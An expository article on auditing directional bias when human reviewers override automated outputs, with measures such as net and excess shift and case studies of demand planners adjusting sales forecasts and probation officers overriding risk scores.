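# Directional bias in human overrides of AI outputs and how to audit it

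## What it means for overrides to lean one way

In many fields, a computer system makes a first judgment on a case and a person reviews it before anyone acts. The system may forecast a product's sales for the next month, mark a spot on a scan as suspicious or give a defendant a risk score. The reviewer either upholds the output or overrides it by replacing it with a different one. Psychologists have compared human judgment with statistical formulas since the 1950s, and aviation researchers have long studied when people trust automation too much. The direction of overrides is a narrower subject. It concerns whether reviewers mostly raise or lower forecasts, or mostly add or lift restrictions, and whether such a lean is a mistake or a fair correction of a system that leans the other way.

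Lawmakers count on reviewers to catch errors. The EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output", according to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text from July 2026. Reviewers who use that power in only one direction may be making the system's decisions worse, or they may be correcting what was wrong with them.

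### From output to override log

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used a very simple review task. They showed 2,784 people ten tables each of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a value that an AI had supposedly read from it, though the researchers had written the values themselves and some were wrong. Participants had to say whether the value was correct, which meant either upholding the AI's output or overriding it. Half of them also had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a value.

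An override log records each such review: the system's output, the reviewer's decision and, ideally, the correct answer. Beck and colleagues had correct answers from expert labels, so they could count overcorrections (right outputs that people changed) and undercorrections (wrong outputs that people left alone). Logs from ordinary work often lack correct answers. The reviewer's decision can also be ambiguous. Participants in the study who had to type in a replacement figure made fewer corrections than those who only had to click "incorrect", so an upheld output can mean that the reviewer agreed or that disagreeing was too much trouble.

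An override log usually doesn't show what the reviewer would have decided alone, since few workplaces collect an answer before the reviewer sees the AI's output. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, collected unaided answers in an experiment that compared 236 West Point cadets with members of the public. Participants first identified a military target unaided, then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

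An override has a direction whenever the possible outputs lie on a scale that matters to someone. On a numerical scale, the direction is the sign of the final value minus the output. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, gave 373 people written accounts of events such as car accidents, along with the verdicts of a fictitious lie-detecting AI on a scale from −50 (a confident "lie") to +50 (a confident "true"). A participant who changes −45 to −10 overrides the AI upwards, towards believing the writer. People moved further from the AI's verdict the more confident it was, especially when it judged an account to be a lie, and their changes either left accuracy unchanged or reduced it.

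Part of this may be due to the limits of the scale. A verdict of −45 leaves 95 points of room above it and 5 below, so even random changes would mostly go up. Comparing the two ends of the scale avoids this problem, and there people still departed more from confident accusations than from confident acquittals. The size of each change matters too. Planners who raise nine forecasts by one unit each and lower a tenth forecast by nine units have made nine of their ten overrides upwards but left the total unchanged.

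In a yes/no decision, the system either flags a case (as high risk, suspicious or against the rules) or clears it, so an override can move the decision by only one step. Overturning a flag moves the decision down and overturning a clearance moves it up, where "up" just means "towards flagging".

### The two-by-two table

Take N cases, of which the system flags F and clears C. Reviewers overturn d of the flags (down) and u of the clearances (up). An invented example with 1,000 cases fills in the table:

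| | Final decision: flag | Final decision: clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System's output: flag | F − d = 80 | d = 20 | F = 100 |
| System's output: clear | u = 20 | C − u = 880 | C = 900 |
| Total | F − d + u = 100 | C − u + d = 900 | N = 1,000 |

Four measures come out of it.

| Measure | Formula | Example | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional override rate, flags | d/F | 20% | How likely a flag is to fall on review |
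| Conditional override rate, clearances | u/C | 2.2% | How likely a clearance is to fall on review |
| Upward share of overrides | u/(u + d) | 50% | How many of the overrides add a flag |
| Net shift | (u − d)/N | 0 | How far review moved the total number of flags |

Reviewers overturned 20 of the 100 flags and 20 of the 900 clearances, so they overturned flags at nine times the rate of clearances but left the total number of flags unchanged. Someone who has been flagged and wants to know how likely a review is to reverse the flag can use d/F, while an official who wants to know whether review makes the whole institution stricter needs the net shift. The upward share is useful for describing a set of overrides, but it doesn't account for how many outputs of each kind there were to overturn. It is worthless under one-sided review. If people can contest only flags, for example, u is zero however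 the reviewers behave.

Apart from its sign, the net shift is the "bias index" that Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed in 1993 for two raters who sort the same cases into two categories. Here the two raters are the system and the reviewer. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) defines the index as the difference between the counts in the two cells where the raters disagree, divided by N, the total number of cases. It is zero only if both raters put the same number of cases into each category.

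The plain agreement rate does not show which way overrides lean. In the example, reviewers uphold 96% of outputs. They would also have upheld 96% if they had overturned 40 flags and no clearances, but only 60 of the 100 flags would have remained. And because clearances are so common, a reviewer who cleared every case without looking at it would still agree with the system 90% of the time.

### When a lean is a bias

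None of these measures refers to the truth, so none of them can show that reviewers are biased. Suppose that f of the system's flags are wrong and that m of its clearances are misses, cases that deserved a flag. A reviewer who put every error right would overturn f flags and m clearances, for a net shift of (m − f)/N. That is the warranted shift, the one that would have made the totals right. Whatever is left over is the excess shift:

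**net shift = warranted shift + excess shift**

(u − d)/N = (m − f)/N + [(u − d) − (m − f)]/N

For an audit, directional bias means the excess shift, which is the number of flags after review minus the number of cases that deserved a flag, all divided by N.

Suppose that in the example 40 of the 100 flags are false alarms and 10 of the 900 clearances are misses. Then 70 cases deserve a flag, so the warranted shift is −3%. The reviewers' net shift was zero, so their excess shift is +3%, or 30 flags too many. They are biased towards flagging even though their log has equal numbers of overrides in each direction. If other reviewers overturned 30 flags and no clearances, all their overrides would be downward, but their excess shift would be zero.

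If a system errs mostly one way, good reviewers should correct it mostly the other way. Their override rate for flags should follow the share of flags that are wrong, and their override rate for clearances should follow the share of clearances that are wrong. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, tested whether people treat the two kinds of output separately. Sixty students searched blurred grids of digits for a 3, in most trials after a red cue ("threat") or a green one ("no threat"). Changing the reliability of the green cues made no difference to how students treated red ones. But when only 75% of red cues were right, students stopped giving any weight to green cues as well, although 90% of the green cues were right. With about fifteen students per condition, this result is only suggestive. False alarms warrant a shift down, but here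 they would have led people to overturn more clearances, which is a shift up.

The identity depends only on totals. The reviewers who overturned 30 flags could have chosen all 30 from the 60 correct ones. Every override would then be an error, but their excess shift would still be zero.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that judging bias also requires knowing the unbiased outcome, and that a single decision will rarely prove bias. Their example is a hiring tool whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest. The tool picks three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%. By the provider's standard, the warranted shift is towards inviting more women. The employer may consider the same seven invitations fair, which makes the warranted shift zero. Even when people agree on what counts as right, the outcome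 may be known only for cases decided one way, and an auditor usually has to estimate the excess shift from samples.

### Deference, thresholds and skill

Most research on human review measures how much people defer to a system, not which way their overrides lean. Deferring too much is called automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as over-reliance on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that covers both omission errors (missing a problem because the system failed to detect it) and commission errors (following a wrong directive). *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with alert software that predates modern AI, found both. Participants failed to detect 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software gave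 no alert than when they had no software, and they also acted on false alerts. Omission errors were somewhat more common overall, but the difference was significant in only one of three conditions.

The identity explains why deference has no direction of its own. A reviewer who defers completely has a net shift of zero, so the excess shift is the warranted shift with its sign reversed. The final decisions keep the system's own lean, with too many flags if it is prone to false alarms and too few if it is prone to misses. The usual causes of over-reliance also favor neither direction. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the older experiments, finds complacency where several tasks compete for an operator's attention, and a busy operator has no particular reason to prefer flags to clearances.

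Algorithm aversion means deferring too little to an algorithm, but it doesn't specify the direction of the overrides. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to predict how well MBA students had done, and let them choose whether their own forecasts or a statistical model's would decide their bonus. Those who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecasts. Their choice doesn't show whether the human forecasts were higher or lower than the model's. People can reject an AI's output in either direction. Participants in the lie-detection experiment moved away from the AI's accusations, towards leniency. In 1988, by Kahn and colleagues' account, the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected the AEGIS combat system's correct identification of an aircraft as a civilian airliner, and shot down Iran Air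 Flight 655.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) treats automation bias and algorithm aversion as opposites, over-compliance and under-compliance. Kahn and colleagues prefer to call them conceptually distinct, because a person can avoid over-trusting a system without being averse to it. Either description works when a system produces one kind of output. When it produces both clearances and flags, the same reviewer can show both biases at once, accepting clearances without scrutiny and distrusting every flag. That reviewer's overrides lean downward, changing flags to clearances.

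A reviewer's threshold is separate from their skill. The threshold is how much evidence the reviewer needs before deciding one way rather than the other, and skill is how well they tell right outputs from wrong ones, whatever the threshold. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) gives the textbook rule for the best threshold, expressed as how many times likelier the evidence must be if there is a problem than if there is none. This equals the odds against a problem, multiplied by how much worse a false alarm is than correctly finding no problem, and divided by how much worse a miss is than catching the problem.

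In their mock factory, 40% of items were defective. Participants gained a point for each correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one. Without help, the best threshold for rejecting an item was therefore 1, the odds that an item was intact (1.5) multiplied by the payoff ratio (2/3). With the more accurate of two warning lights, 82% of items with a red light were defective and 91% of items with a green light were intact, so the threshold should have dropped to about 0.15 after a red light and risen to about 6.7 after a green one. Participants who were poor at the task themselves moved their threshold only about half as far as they should have, and did worse than the light alone. Deferring too little in this way can produce surplus overrides of both red and green lights.

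The rule also shows that a positive excess shift need not be a mistake. If misses do serious harm and nobody can tell the cases apart perfectly, an organisation may want more flags than there are problems. The direction of overrides depends on the system's threshold as well as the reviewer's, so a reviewer with a low threshold for flagging will still overturn mostly flags if the system's threshold is lower.

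Skill is the least obvious of these. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill* (2020), which models doctors treating suspected urinary tract infections, represents skill as the amount of noise in what a doctor perceives about a patient. Such noise can make overrides lean one way even when the reviewer has no inclination towards either outcome. Suppose a system makes no errors and produces 100 flags and 900 clearances, and a reviewer mistakenly overturns a random 5% of each. The reviewer overturns 5 flags and 45 clearances, an excess shift of +4%. With 900 flags and 100 clearances, the same error rate gives −4%.

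Incentives can make overrides lean one way even where none of this does. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) treats a recommendation as a default that decision-makers have an incentive to keep, as when a judge is reluctant to overrule a high-risk assessment of a defendant. If releasing the wrong person brings more blame than detaining the wrong one, the judge risks more by overruling "high risk" than "low risk", and the overrides will lean towards detention even if the judge trusts both kinds of output equally.

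## Demand planners who adjust computer forecasts

Companies that make or sell goods forecast the demand for each product to decide how much to produce, buy and ship. A computer usually makes the first forecast, and a demand planner reviews it. Demand planning is a good first case because sales figures eventually come in for every forecast, including those the planner left alone, so an auditor can calculate the excess shift directly. However, companies record sales, which fall short of demand when a product runs out, so a forecast that was right about demand can look too high.

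### How planners change a forecast

The software in most of these studies is much simpler than modern AI. A common method is exponential smoothing, which moves the last forecast part of the way towards the latest sales figure:

new forecast = old forecast + a × (latest sales − old forecast)

With a = 0.2, an old forecast of 600 units and sales of 650 give a new forecast of 610. The method uses only the product's own sales history, so it can't account for a promotion that starts next month. Planners are supposed to supply that kind of knowledge.

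Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, observed how four companies adjusted their forecasts: a pharmaceutical company, a food company, a maker of household products and a retailer. At a regular meeting, staff from forecasting, marketing, sales and production compared the system's forecast with promotional plans, weather forecasts, stock levels and news about customers, then agreed on a final figure. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, report that the pharmaceutical company held 17 of these meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of staff time. A consultant told them that people change more of the forecasts that come up early in a meeting, and accept the later ones with little scrutiny once they are tired.

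Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin, in *Do 'big losses' in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts' behaviour?*, give four reasons why planners adjust forecasts. Planners may know about a coming event, such as a promotion or a strike. They may want the forecast to match a budget or a target set by senior managers. They may distrust a method whose workings they can't see and want a forecast that feels like their own. Or they may see a pattern in random variation. Only the first reason brings in information that the system lacks.

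For a forecast, the warranted shift is actual sales minus the system's forecast, and the excess shift is the final forecast minus actual sales. Petropoulos and colleagues divide the net shift by the warranted shift:

β = (final forecast − system's forecast) / (actual sales − system's forecast)

A β of 1 is a perfect adjustment. A β between 0 and 1 means the planner moved the forecast in the right direction but not far enough, and a β above 1 means the planner moved it too far. A negative β means the planner moved it in the wrong direction. Any value between 0 and 2 makes the forecast more accurate. In an example from Fildes and Goodwin, the system forecasts 600 units, the planner raises this to 650 and the company sells 580, so β is 50/−20, or −2.5. If the company had sold 640, β would have been 1.25, and the change would have helped despite the overshoot.

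### What happened at the four companies

Fildes and colleagues collected about 66,000 records for 1,536 products, each with the system's forecast, the final forecast and actual sales. Planners changed 92% of forecasts at a food company, 63% at a pharmaceutical company and 61% at a household-products company. At a retailer, they changed 14% in one product group and 8% in another. Four people there had more than 26,000 forecasts to make each week, so they probably had no time to change more.

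Slightly more than half of the changes (about 55%) were upward, but these tended to be larger than the cuts. At the manufacturers, the median increase was 20% of the system's forecast and the median cut was 14%. At the retailer, the figures were 33% and 27%. The averages are further apart (58% and 22% at the manufacturers) because a few increases were enormous. Part of the difference comes from the scale, since a forecast can triple but can't fall by more than 100%.

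| | Changes | Median error before | Median error after | Average absolute error, before and after | Changes in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 4,013 | 9.8% too low | 9.4% too high | 29.1%, 39.6% | 34% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 3,392 | 14.0% too high | 2.2% too low | 46.9%, 26.6% | 28% |
| Retailer, raised | 3,049 | 0.0% | 39.2% too high | 32.1%, 64.9% | 51% |
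| Retailer, lowered | 2,409 | 22.3% too high | 3.6% too low | 40.9%, 28.5% | 21% |

This section uses "too low" and "too high" instead of plus and minus signs, which are easy to misread. The 2006 paper defines error as forecast minus sales, but its results use sales minus forecast. Raising forecasts moved the error from +9.8% to −9.4%, which is possible only if the forecast is subtracted from sales.

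The manufacturers' planners were good at choosing which forecasts to raise. The system's forecasts for those products were too low, typically by about 10%, but the planners added about twice as much as they should have and ended up almost as far above sales as the system had been below. They also chose well which forecasts to lower, and got the size of those cuts nearly right. Their excess shift was therefore about +9% on the forecasts they raised and −2% on those they lowered. At the retailer, the forecasts that planners raised had not leaned high or low, so the whole median increase was excess.

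Fildes and colleagues' figures for the manufacturers support their conclusion that planners were too optimistic when raising forecasts, but not their conclusion that planners were also too optimistic when lowering them. Only 46% of the lowered forecasts ended up above sales, so planners cut too much slightly more often than too little.

How much harm the increases did depends on how error is measured. At the manufacturers, the average absolute error on raised forecasts went up by ten percentage points, but the median absolute error fell from 20.2% to 17.6%. A typical increase improved accuracy slightly, while a minority made it much worse. The average also exaggerates the error of forecasts that are too high, because it divides each error by actual sales, so a forecast can be several hundred percent too high but at most 100% too low.

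A change in the wrong direction doesn't always mean the planner judged badly, because sales also vary at random. Suppose a planner knows that a promotion will lift expected sales from 100 to 110, and raises the forecast to match. If random variation has a standard deviation of 20, sales will still come in below 100 about 31% of the time, and the increase will count as wrong each time. The manufacturers' share of wrong-direction changes, 34%, is close to that. The retailer's 51% is harder to excuse, since choosing the direction at random would have done as well.

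Fildes and colleagues considered whether planners had expected the right effect a month too early. If so, one wrong-way change should seldom follow another. But at the manufacturers, 33% of the changes made just after a wrong-way change were also in the wrong direction, and 43% were for upward changes. Larger changes were more often in the right direction. At the manufacturers, 74% of the larger increases went the right way, compared with 55% of the smaller ones, perhaps because planners need good evidence before they risk a big change in front of their managers.

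The published version of the study, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), reports that planners' changes improved accuracy on average at three of the four companies, and that upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones. Earlier research at a British healthcare company, as summarised in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), similarly found that managers were good at picking out inaccurate forecasts, and that their changes improved accuracy overall but made the forecasts too optimistic.

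### More data, and machine-learning forecasts

Four companies is a small sample. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and analysed them all the same way. Planners' changes typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only slightly more than half of products. Upward changes were again more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward changes, especially large ones, typically helped.

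They also found only weak evidence that planners had useful information the system lacked. According to a passage from the 2023 preprint quoted in Doherty's (2024) *A Critical Evaluation of the Assumptions of Forecast Value Added*, planners gave more weight to what was already on their screens: the system's current forecast, the last error and their own last change. One change tended to lead to another, mostly in the same direction. One defence of planners is that they lean upward because they know about promotions. If that were the main reason, their changes should follow market events more closely than their own previous changes.

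The conclusion is inferred from patterns in the numbers, since none of the six data sets recorded why planners made their changes. Two other studies of retail forecasting disagree about when human knowledge helps. *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023) reports a field experiment on machine-learning forecasts for about 1,888 products, in which human input added most when the forecast looked far ahead and uncertainty was low. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* finds, using data from a large retailer, that overrides help when uncertainty is high or there is little sales history.

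Machine-learning systems can account for prices, weather and discounts, so planners should have less to add. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) examined 30 million AI forecasts from 2019 for a large European retailer, one per product per store per day. The planners' bias was again upward, with large increases more common than large cuts. The large increases were often inaccurate, while the large cuts were generally more accurate. On average, the planners' adjustments did not improve accuracy.

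*Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary from the researchers' university, KLU, also reports that planners changed about 5% of the forecasts and that only half of their changes helped. Planners often adjusted for weather or discounts that the system had already taken into account. Counting a discount twice pushes a forecast upward because discounts raise sales, though other double-counting may not. When planners had information the system lacked, such as knowledge of a local event or a competitor's plans, the chance that a change would help rose above 70%.

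*Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) followed a multinational retailer as it replaced a traditional forecasting model with an AI system, and also reported two laboratory experiments. In about 575,000 observations from the retailer, managers lowered forecasts that were too high and raised forecasts that were too low. They made larger changes in response to errors when they believed the forecasts came from AI, and smaller changes as the system improved. Warranted corrections would follow the system's errors in this way, but the manufacturers' planners in the earlier study also chose the right products to adjust and still adjusted too far.

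The upward lean isn't universal. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a field experiment at a spare parts chain that compared products whose forecasts merchants could override with products that ran on an algorithm alone. The overrides changed forecasts by an average of only 0.32, with a standard deviation of about 49, according to the study's web appendix. The merchants had almost no lean because their large changes in both directions nearly cancelled out, and they were skilled enough that the changes reduced the variance of the forecast errors.

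*Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) gives the planner's job of revising a statistical forecast to a language model agent. The agent can choose only from a limited set of actions and has to back each one with evidence, which would at least leave a recorded reason for each change.

### Optimism, office politics and unequal costs

Overconfidence alone can't explain the upward bias. A planner who puts too much faith in market news should adjust too far both up and down, but the manufacturers' planners overshot badly only when they raised forecasts. They must have found good news more persuasive than bad news, or felt more comfortable defending a high forecast than a low one.

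Fildes and Goodwin favour optimism as the explanation. They think planners can't help being too hopeful when they estimate the effect of a promotion, and that they pick up the enthusiasm of colleagues in sales and marketing. *Forecasting* (2020), an encyclopedic review of the field, also suggests wishful thinking, but only as a possible cause. The sales data fit this explanation, but they would look the same if planners had raised forecasts to please someone.

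Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, argues in *Delusions of Success* (2013) that many overly optimistic forecasts are deliberate. He and his colleagues found that errors in transport project forecasts stayed the same size and frequency for 70 years. He reasons that honest optimists would have learned from their mistakes, so the better explanation is political pressure to get projects approved, with little penalty for being wrong.

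This test doesn't work as well for demand planners. None of the four companies' systems gave planners a reliable way to see whether their past changes had helped, and none of the companies kept useful records of why planners made them. An honest optimist could therefore be wrong for years without finding out, even though planners get results every week or month and ought to learn even faster.

Planners are certainly under pressure, but not always to forecast high. Fildes and colleagues cite an earlier study of a multinational company in which 92% of forecasters thought office politics influenced their forecasts, but they weren't asked in which direction. Sales staff whose bonus depends on beating the forecast have a reason to keep it low, while a marketing manager who wants stock for a campaign has a reason to raise it. In a 1994 survey of American companies, 70% of respondents preferred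 to forecast too low. At the four companies, all the forecasters said that accuracy was a goal and that senior managers did not change the final figures. The pharmaceutical company admitted that it preferred to forecast too high, yet its forecasts showed the least bias of the four.

The most respectable reason for a lean is that the two kinds of error have different costs. Running out of a product loses sales and annoys customers, while overstocking ties up money and may end in waste. In a survey that Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024) cite in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, 64% of forecasters considered forecasting too low the costlier mistake. If each unit of unmet demand costs s and each unsold unit costs w, the cheapest stock level is the one that will cover demand with probability

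s / (s + w)

If demand follows a bell curve with a mean of 500 units and a standard deviation of 50, a stock of 550 will be enough about 84% of the time. That is the right level if running short by one unit costs about five times as much as having one left over. Consumer-goods companies usually aim higher. The lowest target Fahimnia and colleagues had seen was 85%, and the retailers who supplied their data required 98.5%, which in this example means a stock of about 610.

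Fildes and Goodwin found that planners at the retailer in the four-company study might raise a forecast of 500 units to 550 because they thought 550 would cover all but the most extreme demand. The planners called the result a forecast, but it was a decision about how much to stock. This probably accounts for much of the retailer's large excess shift, and it makes comparing those "forecasts" with actual sales unfair to the planners.

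Whether such a margin is a bias depends on what the number is for. An order quantity of 550 may be right, but 550 is 50 units too high as an estimate of demand. Stock-control software is generally designed to take an unbiased forecast and add its own safety stock. If it adds another 50 units to the planner's 550, the company ends up with twice the intended margin.

The retailer's safety margin was also haphazard. Its planners had never worked out what risk of running out they would accept, or checked whether their changes led to too much stock. The forecasts they left alone, about nine in ten, were only 1.4% too high at the median, and those they lowered ended up slightly too low. Planners guarding against empty shelves should have kept those forecasts high too, unless only the products whose forecasts they raised needed protection. The need for a safety margin therefore excuses some of the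 upward bias, but the company couldn't have said how much.

Planners may also add a margin without meaning to. Fahimnia and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people raised their forecasts when they saw a high target for product availability, even though they were told to predict the most likely demand and earned more for accuracy. In their own experiment with 313 people, most of them experienced forecasters, high targets led to more over-forecasting during promotions. Whether the product was perishable made no clear difference, although overstocking costs more for food that spoils.

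Fildes and Goodwin recommend that planners first estimate the most likely demand, then adjust for the costs of being wrong as a separate step. If planners record both numbers, an auditor can check the estimate against sales and the adjusted figure against the company's policy.

### Forecast value added

Many companies evaluate their planners with a method called forecast value added, which compares the forecast's accuracy before and after each step in the process. The starting point is a naive forecast, which usually repeats the last sales figure. The software adds value if its forecast is more accurate than the naive one, and the planner adds value if the final forecast is more accurate than the software's. If several departments change the forecast in turn, the company can score each one.

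At the manufacturers, when planners lowered the system's forecast, the average absolute error was 41.4% for the naive forecast, 46.9% for the system's and 26.6% for the final one. The system's error was 5.5 points higher than the naive forecast's, and the planners' changes then cut it by 20.3 points. When planners raised the system's forecast, the errors were 39.8%, 29.1% and 39.6%. The system's error was 10.7 points lower than the naive forecast's, but the planners' changes reversed nearly all of that improvement.

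The usual single score hides this difference. The manufacturers' planners gained 3.6 points on average over all 7,405 forecasts they changed. If they had been free to lower forecasts but not to raise them, the average gain over those 7,405 would have been about 9 points. That is two and a half times as much, which shows why a company should score the two directions separately. Fildes and Goodwin calculate a gain of over 20 points, but that is an average over the lowered forecasts alone.

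Doherty, who works for the supply-chain software company Lokad, thinks forecast value added is useful once, as a shock to overconfident planners, and wasteful as a routine. He objects that it doesn't distinguish insight from luck. If a marketing manager raises the forecast for apples because of a new slogan, and apple sales go up for some other reason, the manager gets the credit. He also argues that accuracy isn't the same as profit, and that departments will make pointless changes to look useful. He would rather spend the money on better automated forecasts, and points out that the 50 best entries in a large forecasting competition based on Walmart's sales all used machine learning.

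*Foresight*, the journal that published his critique, printed five commentaries in the same issue, including "Using FVA the Right Way" and "FVA Remains Relevant and Valuable". Michael Gilliland, whose 2010 book made the method popular, had already warned that results from a single period can be due to chance, and that a company should weigh any gain in accuracy against its cost.

The objection about luck is weak when there are thousands of changes. Luck can explain one marketing manager's success, but not why thousands of cuts succeed while thousands of increases fail. Doherty is right that the score doesn't show whether planners had good reasons, but an audit of direction doesn't depend on their reasons.

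His point about money is harder to answer. The spare-parts experiment measured profit directly, and products whose forecasts merchants could override earned 4.92% more on average. But the tenth of products with the highest margins accounted for about two thirds of the net gain, and overrides reduced profit in three of the lower-margin tenths. Kesavan and colleagues also confirm that a more accurate forecast need not be a more profitable one. For an auditor, measuring the excess shift in units is therefore only a first step, because a small shift on an expensive product may matter more than a large one on a cheap product.

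### Correcting the lean by regression

If planners overshoot in a regular way, a company can keep their judgment and correct its size. The simplest correction is to cut every change in half, a version of a rule that Blattberg and Hoch proposed in 1990 for combining managers' forecasts with a model's. A more careful method uses a regression to work out from past records how much of each change the company should believe:

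corrected forecast = a × system's forecast + b × planner's change

If a and b are both 1, the planner's forecast stands. If b is 0.5, the company keeps half of the change, so when a planner raises a forecast from 100 to 140, the corrected figure is 120. The regression picks the values of a and b that would have brought past forecasts closest to actual sales. Fildes and colleagues estimated them separately for increases and cuts, using roughly the first 80% of each company's records, and then tested the correction on the rest. These were the average absolute errors in the test:

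| | System alone | Planner's forecast | Change cut in half | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 32.3% | 42.5% | 38.1% | 32.9% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 52.6% | 29.8% | 49.3% | 28.6% |
| Retailer, raised | 30.3% | 47.7% | 38.5% | 27.4% |
| Retailer, lowered | 35.2% | 23.6% | 27.8% | 18.9% |

Halving every change helps with the increases but loses much of the benefit of the cuts. The regression avoids this because it can shrink increases and leave cuts almost unchanged. But for the manufacturers' increases, it only brought the average error back to about that of the system alone. The median error was lower after the correction, at 18.9% compared with 21.0% for the system alone, so the planners' increases did contain some useful information.

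Later work supports the approach. Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero Arenas (2010), in *Judgmental Adjustments to Demand Forecasts*, found that a considerable part of the error in final forecasts was predictable, and that a model using only the size of the planner's change was a simple and robust way to remove it. A debiasing procedure also improved the forecasts in the 2025 re-analysis. Wibowo (2024), in *When and how to adjust statistical forecasts in supply chains?*, used machine learning to find rules for when a company should accept a planner's judgment. The direction of the judgment and the accuracy of the statistical forecast mattered most, and the resulting policy improved accuracy by roughly 3 to 11 percentage points.

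This kind of correction works only while planners keep behaving as they did in the records. Fildes and colleagues warn that planners may put in less effort once they know a formula will alter their figures, or may distort their figures to get around it. A planner who expects the software to halve every increase can ask for twice as much. The company would then have to estimate a and b again from newer records, so it would need to keep the planners' original figures.

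## Probation officers who change risk scores

Probation and parole officers supervise people serving a sentence in the community or released from prison under conditions. Many officers use a tool that estimates each person's risk of reoffending, and they can override the result. As in demand planning, outcomes are available for every case, because arrest records cover people whether or not an officer changed their risk level. But an override also changes how closely the officer supervises someone, which may affect whether that person reoffends.

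### From points to a risk level

US federal probation officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA). The officer scores a person on 15 items covering criminal history, education and employment, drug and alcohol use, social networks, and attitudes, then adds up the points. A total of 0 to 5 means low risk, 6 to 9 low/moderate, 10 to 12 moderate, and 13 or more high. An officer who thinks a total of 5 understates the risk can supervise the person at a higher level. The Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI), which Quebec used for years, works the same way but has 43 scored items and five levels.

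Both tools are actuarial scores, not machine-learning models. Researchers chose items statistically associated with reoffending, and each tool adds up the scores on those items. *Beyond Traditional Risk Scores* (2025) compares this kind of addition with a machine-learning algorithm, using 45,535 LS/CMI assessments from Quebec.

### Which way officers move people

The largest study, *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020), examined 259,571 people in the US federal system whom officers first assessed between 2012 and 2017. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory–Ontario Revision* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) covered 40,539 people in Ontario. In Quebec, *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI* (Parent, Bilodeau and colleagues, 2023) looked at young people, and *Betting Against the Odds* (Frechette and Lussier, 2021) looked at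 adults.

Two other studies found more downward than upward overrides. One is a 2018 Canadian study by Guay and Parent, which Cohen and colleagues summarise. The other, *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023), examined parolees in the state of Georgia whose scores were next to a cut-off between levels.

| | People | Overridden | Share of overrides that went up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal system | 259,571 | 10.6% | 99% |
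| Ontario | 40,539 | 15.4% | 94.1% |
| Quebec, young people | 597 | 32.5% | 93% |
| Quebec, adults | 15,744 | 4.1% | 76.5% |
| Canada, Guay and Parent | 3,646 | 6.5% | 39% |
| Georgia, near cut-offs | 8,352 | 26% | 43% |

Ontario's net shift was about +13.6% of everyone assessed, counting each person once regardless of how many levels they moved. The Georgia row uses the study's level-by-level counts, which add up to 941 moves up and 1,254 down. The study's summary table swaps these totals, as the averages in the same table show.

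### Overrides that policy prescribes

Some overrides follow a rule more than an officer's own judgment. US federal policy named four groups whose level officers could change on grounds set in advance: people convicted of sex offences, people with a pattern of persistent violence, people with severe mental illness, and young people with long criminal records. Officers had to write a full justification for a discretionary override, meaning one made for any other reason. A supervisor had to approve both kinds.

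Policy overrides made up 52% of the total in the 2020 study, and most of them were for sex offences. Officers put 93% of the people in that group into the highest level, whatever their score. The policy recommended this as a temporary step while the officer assessed how dangerous the person was. The officer was then supposed to lower the level if the danger was small. A log of initial assessments therefore records the temporary level but not any later reduction. The courts have since changed the policy, and officers now complete a background investigation before they assign a level.

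Discretionary overrides, about 98% of which raised the risk level, are better evidence of officers' own leanings than policy overrides. But officers often recorded policy overrides as discretionary. *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016) covered 58,524 assessments from the early part of the same period. In its search of the written reasons for 3,121 discretionary overrides, 45% gave a policy reason, such as a sex offence. Policy overrides also left officers some choice, since about a quarter of people convicted of sex offences kept their original risk level.

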